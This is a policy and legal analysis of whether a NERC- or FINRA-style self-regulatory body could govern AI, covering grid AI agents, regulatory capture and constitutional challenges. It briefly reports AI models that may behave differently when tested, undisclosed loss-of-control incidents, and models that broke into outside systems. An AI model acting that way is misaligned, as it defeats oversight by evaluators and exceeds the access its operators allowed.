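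Several plans partly address AI autonomy. Covino warns about autonomous agents in important industries, and Thomas includes autonomous behavior among the risks that developers should test for. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, which might encourage caution but would apply only after the harm. The September agreement calls for companies to stop their models from hacking into other systems. That would help protect a utility from an outside AI system but would not limit one that the utility had put in charge of its equipment.

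Thomas's rules for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would apply directly to some utilities. A utility could use such a model only if the model appeared on a government registry and the utility attested that it had not retrained the model in a way that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous. A utility that met these conditions could have the model advise its operators or let the model open circuit breakers by itself, and the registry would treat both uses the same way.

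A test before release cannot easily distinguish between them, because the danger depends on where the model works. Suppose two utilities run the voltage-control agent on the same approved model. One has installed a limiter that allows only two switching actions every 15 minutes, and the other has connected the model directly to all its equipment. The developer's test results are the same for both, so only somebody who studied each utility's network and controls could see that the second arrangement is much more dangerous.

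A size threshold creates a different gap. A utility might train a small model on its own records to decide when to disconnect customers. If the training took 10²⁰ operations, that would be one-millionth of Thomas's threshold. The model would be useless for designing a weapon, so a regulator of frontier models would have no reason to examine it. It could still black out a city if the utility let it act alone and it responded wrongly to a faulty sensor.

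A regulator of frontier developers could still help whoever approved AI autonomy on the grid. It could require developers to disclose failed tests, serious errors at other customers, and other information that a small utility may be unable to get by contract. Thomas's plan would collect much of this information through audits, but it does not provide for sharing any of it with NERC or the companies that run the grid.

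## Do the conditions that suited the grid to self-regulation hold for AI?

NERC's leaders long argued that the power industry could regulate itself because its companies shared one grid and had good reason to watch each other. If they were right about why self-regulation could work, a similar body for AI should work best where AI companies also share a system and have good reason to watch each other.

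Macey and colleagues draw three general conditions for self-regulation from earlier research. Companies should know things about their industry that a government would struggle to learn. They should gain something from policing each other fairly, which is most likely when they are few, similar and closely connected. And the industry's interests should match the public's, or someone must be able to hold the industry to account.

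For the grid, this meant six more specific conditions. Infrastructure operators that use AI, at least those on the grid, meet most of them, but the developers that train the models meet few.

| Condition | AI developers | Infrastructure operators that use AI |
|---|---|---|
| One company's failure harms the others | Mainly through politics and reputation | Yes on the grid, less so elsewhere |
| Safety is measurable | In part | Usually, by its physical effects |
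| Engineers agree on how to achieve it | No | About the equipment, but not about the AI |
| Many companies with different interests take part | No, only a handful | Yes |
| Companies can recover the cost of safety | Only from customers who could go elsewhere | Regulated utilities often can |
| Everyone can see failures | Often not | Yes, though the AI's role may be unclear |

### Do AI companies share a danger?

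On August 14, 2003, one utility's failure to trim trees near its power lines helped cause a blackout across eight states, because the utilities' grids were connected. AI developers have no such physical link. If criminals use one developer's model to attack a hospital, other developers' models keep running, and those developers may even gain customers.

AI developers do share a political danger. A study of nuclear safety after the Three Mile Island accident described the operators of American reactors as "hostages of each other", because a meltdown at one plant could ruin the whole industry. Thomas recounts a milder case in 2026, when the government restricted Anthropic's models and then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Each developer therefore has some reason to worry about a careless rival. But a company can also reduce political danger by lobbying or keeping its failures quiet, and neither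 would help a utility whose neighbor's lines were failing.

Utilities are still physically linked when one of them lets an AI agent switch its equipment, so a bad decision could overload its neighbors' lines. The link is weaker in other industries. A failed water plant in one city, for example, does not usually disable the plant in the next. Operators that all use the same AI model could still fail together, but watching each other would not help them much if that model were flawed.

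### Can regulators measure safety?

Grid engineers have numerical targets. Frequency must stay close to 60 hertz, voltages must stay within limits, and the system must survive the loss of any single line or generator. Utilities can dispute how to meet these targets, but they can't dispute the meter readings.

An AI regulator could measure some things, such as whether a model gives working instructions for a known type of cyberattack. Measuring whether a model will behave safely when acting alone would be much harder, especially if the model behaves differently during tests. Regulators also lack a good measure for deciding which developers to regulate. Thomas would use the amount of computation used to train a model, but acknowledges that this reflects the model's scale rather than its abilities. Grid operators have an easier task, because they can judge an AI agent that controls voltage by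 what happens to the voltage.

A precise number can also give false confidence. Grid planners have long relied on a reserve margin, the amount by which generating capacity exceeds expected peak demand. NERC uses 15% for most regions that do not set their own target. With that margin, a region with a peak of 10,000 MW would have 11,500 MW of capacity, enough to cover several separate breakdowns. But if a freeze disabled a third of that capacity at once, only about 7,700 MW would be left. Macey and colleagues argue that the margin is a poor guide because plants can fail together. A regulator that approved AI agents one at a time, because each had a low error rate, could likewise overlook the risk of many agents failing at once.

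### Who knows enough to write the rules?

Expertise is the best argument for self-regulation in both industries. Macey and colleagues accept that NERC can draw on practical knowledge that FERC lacks, partly because FERC struggles to match industry pay for engineers. AI developers may have an even greater advantage over regulators, since they build the models and see test results they never publish.

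But an industry can know more than the government and still not know enough to write good rules. NERC's members understand large conventional power plants very well. They have been less competent with rooftop solar panels, small batteries and the inverters that connect them to the grid, and NERC took years to write adequate rules for inverters. Almost everything in frontier AI is new, so an AI body would always be dealing with unfamiliar technology, which is where NERC has done worst.

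Some disputes are about policy rather than expertise. In 2010, when industry representatives told FERC that better communication would settle most of their disagreements, Commissioner Marc Spitzer asked whether some of the deadlock came from a dispute over policy. Engineers can calculate how far a branch must be from a wire, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk of a catastrophe the public should accept in return for faster progress in AI.

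### Who pays, and who notices a failure?

Most of the utilities that set up NERC in 1968 could pass the cost of reliability on to their customers. By 2022, independent producers generated about 47% of the country's electricity. If one of them spends more on reliability, its power becomes more expensive and grid operators use its plants less often.

This can leave power plants unprepared for cold weather. First and Faugust cite a finding that in 2019, eight years after a freeze had shut down plants across the Southwest, a third of the generator owners and operators surveyed still had no winter provisions. When NERC proposed stricter standards, some companies argued that they first needed a guaranteed way to recover the cost. FERC approved the standards in 2023 without one, saying that companies could seek the money in other proceedings. Regulators can therefore impose a binding rule without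 guaranteeing cost recovery, but companies are less likely to take the same precautions voluntarily.

AI developers are poor candidates for a voluntary system because they compete on price and speed, and no regulator guarantees their revenue. Some customers may pay more for a safer model, but many of the people whom an accident could harm are not customers. A mandatory rule would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, at least among the companies it covered. Regulated utilities that deploy AI can ask their state regulators to let them recover the cost of safeguards, but independent generators don't have that option.

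Blackouts are also hard to hide, whereas an AI failure inside a developer's own computers may never become public. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. Developers sometimes disclose such failures, as Anthropic did after its models broke into outside systems, but outsiders cannot tell how many they leave out.

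Even when everyone can see that the grid has failed, people can disagree about who is responsible. After the 2021 blackouts in Texas, gas companies, power companies, state agencies and legislators blamed one another, and some wrongly treated wind farms as the main cause. If an AI agent contributed to a blackout, the utility and the developer would probably blame each other too, and investigators would need records of what the agent measured and did.

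### Do NERC's rules favor established companies?

Macey and colleagues argue that the conditions for self-regulation have weakened for the grid as well. They contend that the traditional utilities that dominate NERC have a financial interest in slowing their new competitors, and that NERC favors the large coal, gas and nuclear plants these utilities know best.

Their first piece of evidence is the makeup of NERC's registered voters, who are divided into ten segments. In 2023 they included 125 transmission owners, 117 generators and 105 utilities that supply customers, but only eight electricity customers and three government bodies. A utility that does all three jobs can vote in all three segments, while a solar company usually votes only as a generator. The utility may also have influence over regional grid operators and regional entities, which would give it a voice in as many as five segments.

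Under NERC's weighting formula, if every registered voter took part and all the transmission owners and supply utilities voted no, they could block a draft with the help of just over half the generators. NERC plans to combine generators with power marketers. With the same voters and formula, the owners and utilities would then need only about a fifth of the merged segment.

The industry also has influence through NERC's reliability reports. NERC publishes them under its own name, but the regional entities supply the data and often draft the sections on their own regions. Macey and colleagues say that SERC, the regional entity for the Southeast, consists entirely of large utilities. When NERC reports that the Southeast has enough generating capacity, it is therefore relying on the utilities' own assessment, though it does have other industry experts review each region's data.

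Others then use these reports to support their own plans. In 2017 the Department of Energy mentioned NERC documents 161 times in support of its proposal to guarantee the income of coal and nuclear plants.

A case from Michigan shows how a company can profit from a neutral technical rule. In 2014 Wisconsin Electric asked NERC to certify a separate balancing authority for the state's Upper Peninsula. NERC approved the new authority after checking that it had suitable staff, tools and procedures. Within the new boundary, closing one of Wisconsin Electric's coal plants would have broken a NERC standard, so the company could recover the plant's costs from other utilities that served the peninsula. Those utilities accused it of drawing the boundary for that purpose. Macey and colleagues do not think NERC meant to favor coal, but NERC did not consider who would pay when it reviewed the request.

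The voting figures are good evidence that utilities can block a standard. The evidence that they have used NERC to hold back cleaner technology is less direct, because much of it concerns reports and decisions by other bodies. Section 215 does not let NERC require anyone to build generating capacity, and states or regional grid operators often choose their own reserve margins. FERC rejected the 2017 plan. The paper also suggests that utilities may use NERC standards to justify small local power lines, which face less competition and scrutiny than regional ones, but it acknowledges that it cannot prove this.

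### Move the power to FERC, or keep pushing NERC?

Macey and colleagues propose remedies of increasing strength:

- Give public representatives about a third of the seats on NERC's board, rebalance the voting segments, and have federal and state officials review NERC's performance.
- Let FERC's own reliability office draft the standards, with NERC as its technical adviser.
- Make FERC a "Reliability Fed", named after the Federal Reserve, with power over reliability standards, the planning and location of transmission lines, and the adequacy of each region's power supply.

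Klass and colleagues add a more modest option, letting FERC change the text of a proposed standard instead of sending it back. Supporters of the larger reforms admit that FERC would need more engineers, that companies could delay its rules in court, and that Canadian provinces would not accept an American agency's authority.

First and Faugust give a more favorable account, in which FERC has kept the existing regime adapting. For example, NERC's version of the 2023 cold weather standard let plant owners exempt themselves from protecting equipment against freezing if they decided that technical, commercial or operational constraints prevented it, and gave them five years to protect existing plants. FERC approved the standard but ordered NERC to write objective criteria for exemptions, have someone other than the owners review them, and shorten the five years. Later that year FERC ordered a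 standard on planning transmission for extreme heat and cold, and it approved the result in February 2025.

In 2013, FERC also let NERC retire 34 requirements that were redundant or did little for reliability, and it withdrew 41 of its own outstanding directives.

First and Faugust describe their own agency's success, but they are frank about one of NERC's failures. After the 2011 freeze, NERC took the first steps toward a cold weather standard, but it dropped the project after one of its committees ranked extreme weather a low priority in 2013. First and Faugust call this "perhaps one of the most regrettable missteps" in NERC's time as the reliability organization.

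Macey and colleagues overstate how much the law limits FERC. They write that an unusually strict rule requires FERC to defer to NERC, and that Congress would have to change the law before FERC could request specific amendments. But FERC does not presume that NERC is right, and it has issued hundreds of directives for specific changes. They also write that NERC's cold weather project began after the 2021 disaster, but it began two years before the disaster.

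But the defense also supports part of their criticism. FERC had to close the loophole in the cold weather standard and order a full set of rules for inverters. The regime has adapted largely because FERC, its supervisor, kept pushing for changes. That supports strong supervision but gives little reason to trust the industry to modernize its own rules. Nobody has tested whether FERC would write better standards itself.

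### Could a few developers capture an AI regulator?

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy points out in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 brokerage firms, while an AI body might begin with a handful of developers. No single broker matters much to FINRA. If a five-member AI body copied NERC's two-thirds vote, any two developers could block a rule.

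A few member companies can watch each other more easily than thousands can, but they can also agree more easily on rules that suit them all and burden newcomers. Hoefer still supports the idea, provided that members do not decide which companies the rules cover, federal review is real, and the regime expires after five years unless Congress renews it.

The September letter instead asks Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits. It argues that AI companies have repeatedly released products that endanger users and cannot be trusted to write the rules for public safety. The letter does not discuss self-regulatory organizations, but its demand seems to rule out one that writes the rules and leaves the government only to approve them. The letter also does not explain how the government would acquire the necessary expertise.

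Thomas proposes several safeguards against capture. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three seats, much as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Developers would elect the industry governors together, because a seat for each company would make the board too large and could help a company push rules that suited it alone. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

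A narrow majority offers limited protection. On a board like FINRA's, 10 industry governors voting together would need only two of the 12 others to win. Some critics also say that many of FINRA's public governors have close ties to the financial industry. Under Thomas's plan, a new independent governor would need support from most industry governors and most independent ones. Thomas wants governors the industry respects, but this rule would also let the industry reject anyone it expected to be difficult.

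NERC's board is formally more independent than this, since no current industry representatives sit on it, but an industry committee elects the trustees, and they have included former utility executives. This board was in place when NERC dropped its cold weather project in 2013. It later pushed through rules that the industry had resisted, but only after FERC had ordered them and set deadlines. Independent governors therefore seem to help most when they can overrule the industry and have an order to carry out. Thomas's design improves on NERC's in one respect, by letting the board approve rules without an industry ballot.

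Developers may also want the regulator to examine their rivals, but this rivalry would probably help catch violations more than it would raise the level of safety required. A given rule costs some companies more than others, so at least one developer should usually benefit from its enforcement. Rivals on the grid do expose each other's behavior, as power marketers did in the 1990s and the utilities did in Michigan. But a company that wants strict enforcement against a competitor does not necessarily want strict rules for everyone. Many generators shared an interest in avoiding the cost of winter protection, and competition among them did not produce a standard.

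Thomas's strongest reply is to have a supervisor that can write rules and punish violations itself. Of his replies, this has the best support from the grid's history, since most of the successful pressure on NERC came from FERC's orders. But a supervisor must also be willing to use its powers, and Macey and colleagues complain that FERC has often been too timid.

The grid's history also supports Hoefer and Thomas's view on who should decide which companies the rules cover. FERC had to intervene after the Northeast's own definition of the grid left out important lines in New York City.

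Hoefer's five-year limit would be stricter than anything NERC faces, since NERC only has to submit an assessment of its own performance to FERC every five years. An expiry date would make an AI body justify itself to Congress. It could also leave developers with no binding rules if Congress failed to act in time.

### Foreign and open-weight models

Anyone who wants to supply power to the North American grid has to connect to it, which gives the authorities a place to apply the rules. AI has no such connection point, because people can use a foreign company's model over the internet or download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.

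Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote and no seats on the board. Their staff could not get the security clearances needed for some tests, and Congress would not let a Chinese company help write American safety rules. The law would instead bind the American businesses that provide access to foreign models. Cloud companies, resellers and businesses that build products on these models could not offer a foreign model until the AI body had certified the version used in the United States.

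Open-weight models are harder to cover, because their developers may have no reason to cooperate and nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded. The supervisor would test models for the government registry at public expense. If a model failed, whoever submitted it could propose a fix and pay for another test.

Thomas concedes that a determined individual could get around these rules, but expects them to reach most businesses, which account for most use and much of the risk. That may be adequate for ordinary commercial products, but it is less reassuring for biological weapons or cyberattacks, where a few determined people could do most of the harm. For the long run, Thomas favors Google's suggestion that each country test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals. That would require governments to trust each other's tests, which may be difficult for the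 United States and China.

The gap matters much less for rules about how infrastructure operators use AI. A utility in Ohio has to follow NERC's standards whether its software comes from California or China, and whether it rents or downloads the model. A standard that limited which equipment an AI agent could switch would therefore apply to that utility in every case. But it would not protect the grid from an attack by an outsider using an unregistered model.

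## Would a private AI regulator survive in court?

A company ordered to switch off its AI agent, or fined for letting it act, could sue, arguing that no private organization may exercise such power. Judges would then look mainly at how much control a government agency had over the organization.

### The limits on private lawmaking

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may exercise regulatory power only under government authority and supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) gives two justifications for the doctrine. First, the Constitution divides federal power among Congress, the president and the courts, and they may not give it to outsiders. Second, the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking liberty or property without due process, and a company may be denied fair treatment if its competitors write the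 rules it must obey.

Two coal cases mark the boundary of how much regulatory power Congress can give private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which large producers and mine workers negotiated wages and hours that then bound smaller producers. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a revised law under which boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could "approve, disapprove, or modify" them.

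The Court returned to the issue in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private corporation prepares the estimates that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses to set telephone companies' payments into a subsidy fund. The challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped these figures. The Court said it was enough that the figures could not take effect "without an agency's say-so", however freely the agency gave it.

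That helps any private regulator whose rules need approval, but the help is limited because the corporation made no policy, and the FCC appointed its board and could revise its figures. A private AI regulator would have to make policy by deciding how much risk the public should accept.

### Has anyone challenged NERC's structure?

No court appears to have ruled on whether NERC's powers satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine. *Alcoa v. FERC* only upheld the way NERC divides its costs, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Alcoa, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Comm'n* (2009). FERC's summary of the case lists two questions, neither about private power: whether Alcoa could still challenge a funding method that FERC had already approved, and whether the method was reasonable.

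The lack of a direct challenge is only weak evidence that NERC would win one. Utilities have had little reason to challenge a body whose rules they help write. Data center owners, who may soon have to follow standards that utilities voted on, might have more reason to do so.

NERC does have good arguments, since FERC must approve every standard and can review any penalty before it takes effect.

### What the horseracing cases decided

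The most relevant recent cases concern thoroughbred racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervised the Authority but had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view.

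The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in November 2022 that this gave the Authority too much power. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. Both the Fifth and Sixth Circuits have since held that this change solved the problem with rulemaking.

The appeals courts still disagree about enforcement under the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act. After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court told them to reconsider their decisions. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025, but the Fifth Circuit again struck down the law's enforcement provisions on June 11, 2026.

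Judge Duncan wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority could investigate, search, fine and sue without the FTC's permission. A fine took effect at once unless the FTC or its administrative judge paused it. In one case, the Authority's investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had left in a trailer, and the veterinarian received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. Duncan compared the system to letting car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing only the fines. Some people will also settle before the FTC examines their cases.

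The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC had enough control over the Authority because it could regulate the Authority's investigations and review every sanction from scratch. The federal government agrees. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jockey accused of using the whip too often. The FTC could watch the same video of the race and reach its own decision, so the Authority's finding would amount to a recommendation.

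The government also points out that since December 2025 an FTC rule has required the FTC's approval before the Authority issues a subpoena or sues. Duncan denied that such rules could save the law, because an agency cannot rewrite the division of powers that Congress enacted. Congress could avoid this dispute in an AI law by writing the overseeing agency's control over enforcement into the statute.

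The government asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The request was still pending on September 8, according to the Congressional Research Service.

NERC's position differs from the Authority's in several ways. The two horseracing columns follow the Fifth Circuit's reading of the law.

| Question | Horseracing, 2020 law | Horseracing, amended law | NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
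| Can the agency reject a rule because it disagrees with the policy? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the agency change the text itself? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the agency penalize a company directly? | No | No | Yes |
| When can the private body's penalty take effect? | At once, unless the agency pauses it | At once, unless the agency pauses it | After at least 30 days' notice to FERC |
| Can the agency withdraw the private body's role? | No | No | Yes |

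NERC should therefore be easier to defend on enforcement. FERC also reviews settlements as it does other penalties, which partly addresses Duncan's worry that settled cases escape supervision. But NERC and the regional entities still audit companies without asking FERC first, and the Fifth Circuit treats investigation as an exercise of government power.

A private AI regulator that could fine companies before any government agency reviewed the decision would be at serious risk of being struck down in the Fifth Circuit. It would be more likely to survive if the agency could take over its investigations, bring cases itself and stop a penalty before it took effect.

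### Bans and fines raise different problems

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a brokerage firm tried to stop FINRA from expelling it through a fast-track procedure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that expulsion can shut a firm out of the securities business altogether. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. concluded that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not decide whether FINRA itself was constitutional.

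An order forbidding a developer to release its main model could do similar damage. An AI body would therefore be on safer legal ground if it recommended such a ban and left the agency to impose it. Ordering a utility to stop its AI agent from acting alone is less drastic, since the agent could still advise and operators could take over. A short suspension followed by prompt agency review might survive a court challenge that a permanent ban would not.

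Some suspensions would need no new order. If an agency-approved standard required a limiter that automatically returned control to operators, the utility would be following a federal rule, and the private body would not have to make an emergency decision.

Fines raise the separate question of whether the accused has a right to a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had its own administrative judge fine an investment manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud. The Supreme Court held that they had a right to a jury trial because the penalty was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled fraud claims that courts have long heard.

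The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency impose fines for breaches of new workplace safety duties without a jury. Letting an AI agent switch more equipment than its approval allowed looks more like a breach of a technical safety duty, while lying to the regulator about test results looks more like fraud, but the boundary is uncertain. A private body could also argue that the jury right applies only to penalties the government seeks, though that argument would weaken as the agency took more control of the body's enforcement.

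An order that stops a system from acting is less vulnerable to *Jarkesy*, because courts have traditionally issued such orders without juries. A law could require the agency to seek the largest fines in federal court, where a jury would be available, and leave technical orders to a quicker process. Settlements would also reduce the number of trials, as they have reduced hearings at NERC.

### Who appoints the regulators, and who can fire them?

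On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended the FTC's independence from the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* (Law360, *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*). Thomas reads the decision as letting the president dismiss the leaders of independent agencies generally. FERC's commissioners have similar statutory protection against dismissal, so the president could probably dismiss them too.

If a private AI regulator could ban systems and fine their owners, the president could pressure the agency supervising it to spare a favored company or punish a critic. Even an independent board could resist that pressure only so far, because the nondelegation doctrine requires the agency to have the final say.

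Another objection concerns how the board is chosen. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people who hold continuing federal office and exercise significant federal authority to be appointed in specific ways, usually by the president with the Senate's consent. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA breaks this rule because its staff enforce federal law without such an appointment. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If the argument succeeded, an AI regulator modeled on FINRA would fail too, and NERC would probably face the same challenge.

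The argument has not succeeded in the horseracing litigation. The Fifth Circuit held that the Authority was private under a 1995 Supreme Court test. That test treats a corporation as part of the government if the government created it by law, for public purposes, and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Letting an agency appoint the board would tighten public control, but it could also help turn the organization into part of the government, whose officers must be properly appointed. Thomas avoids some of this risk by letting the supervisor veto board candidates but not choose them.

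The question is still open. Gulf Coast Racing, a racetrack company, has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Appointments Clause applies to the Authority, according to Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks the Court's cases.

### Must the agency be able to rewrite the rules?

FERC cannot edit a NERC standard, so a challenger could cite the words "approve, disapprove, or modify" from the 1940 coal case. The Fifth Circuit's 2022 decision also called the SEC's power to change FINRA's rules the "key distinction" between the securities system and the original horseracing law.

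But that law had a worse defect, since the FTC could not reject a rule over a policy disagreement, whereas FERC can. In 2026 Duncan wrote that the problem had always been that the agency could not second-guess the rules, not that a private body proposed them. *Consumers' Research* also emphasized the agency's approval, although the FCC in that case had the power to revise.

FERC's veto would probably be enough for a court, because it prevents NERC from imposing a rule that FERC opposes. FERC cannot edit NERC's proposals, which mainly hurts the public when a proposed rule is too weak. That is a serious design flaw, but it does not give private companies power over their competitors.

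FERC's firmness with NERC also has some legal value. In 2010, the industry argued that NERC only had to consider FERC's directives. If the industry had won, NERC would now look much less subordinate to FERC.

Congress can avoid this risk when it creates a new AI body. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor could change rules as well as reject them. It could also enforce them directly, because exclusive private enforcement could violate the doctrine. The private body could still impose lighter measures, such as extra testing. The plan fits the recent cases well, though the Fifth Circuit has expressly declined to decide whether even FINRA's similar arrangement is constitutional.

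### Does enough supervision make self-regulation pointless?

The Cato Institute argues that solving the legal problem through agency control defeats the purpose of self-regulation. Loose control lets a private body exercise public power without enough accountability, while tight control subjects it to the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

Cato's evidence comes from the securities industry. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted exchanges to lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve, review and change what the private bodies did. Cato accepts that some of this was justified, but concludes that what was still called self-regulation gradually became federal administration.

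Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, says in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026) that AI companies have more expertise than the government, that ordinary rulemaking is too slow, and that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one run by the US government. But Frazier calls this case for private regulation incomplete, because self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may overlook.

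NERC's history supports part of Cato's argument. FERC did gain influence over time, and the detailed records it required after 2008 slowed enforcement.

The argument fits NERC's rulemaking less well. FERC approved the first cold weather standards in about two months and the ride-through standard for inverters in about eight. In both cases, most of the delay came before FERC's review.

If an AI body dropped NERC's industry ballot and wrote a rule in a month, an eight-month agency review would account for most of the delay. The horseracing law partly addresses this problem by giving the FTC 60 days to decide on a proposed rule. A short deadline would work only if the agency had enough experts to review the rule properly in that time.

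Cato would instead create several specialized private bodies, each under an agency that already has expertise in the subject. These bodies could develop tests and audit companies. Government agencies would either keep the power to impose penalties or block a system, or review the private bodies' decisions to do so before they took effect. This would reduce the legal risk, but the agencies would still need enough expertise to judge the hardest cases, and companies might look for the most lenient body.

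### What a statute would need

A purely voluntary AI body would face little danger from the nondelegation doctrine, because it would have no government power. Its main legal problem would be antitrust law, since competitors would be agreeing on which products to sell and when. If membership were mandatory, the law could protect the companies' cooperation from antitrust claims, but the body would need close government supervision to survive a nondelegation challenge.

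A sound statute would therefore include:

- Mandatory membership: the law defines which companies must join, and the agency decides doubtful cases.
- Approval of rules: no rule takes effect without the agency's consent, even if it misses its deadline, and the agency can reject or change a rule on policy grounds.
- Review of penalties: no fine or lasting ban takes effect until the agency has had a chance to review it, and the agency can investigate and bring cases itself.
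- An antitrust exemption: companies may cooperate on safety rules under the agency's supervision.

The antitrust exemption needs careful limits. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone connections to a Texas securities dealer without explaining why or giving the dealer a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's role as a regulator did not protect it from an antitrust claim. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had packed a private standards meeting with new members to vote down a competing plastic product. The Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, even though many governments routinely adopted the group's standards as law.

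Section 215 contains no express antitrust exemption, and NERC has antitrust guidelines for people who attend its meetings. AI developers may need more protection, because their safety rules could delay a product or keep it off the market. Congress could protect work on proposed rules and compliance with approved ones, while leaving companies liable for secret deals on prices or for using a safety vote to exclude a competitor.
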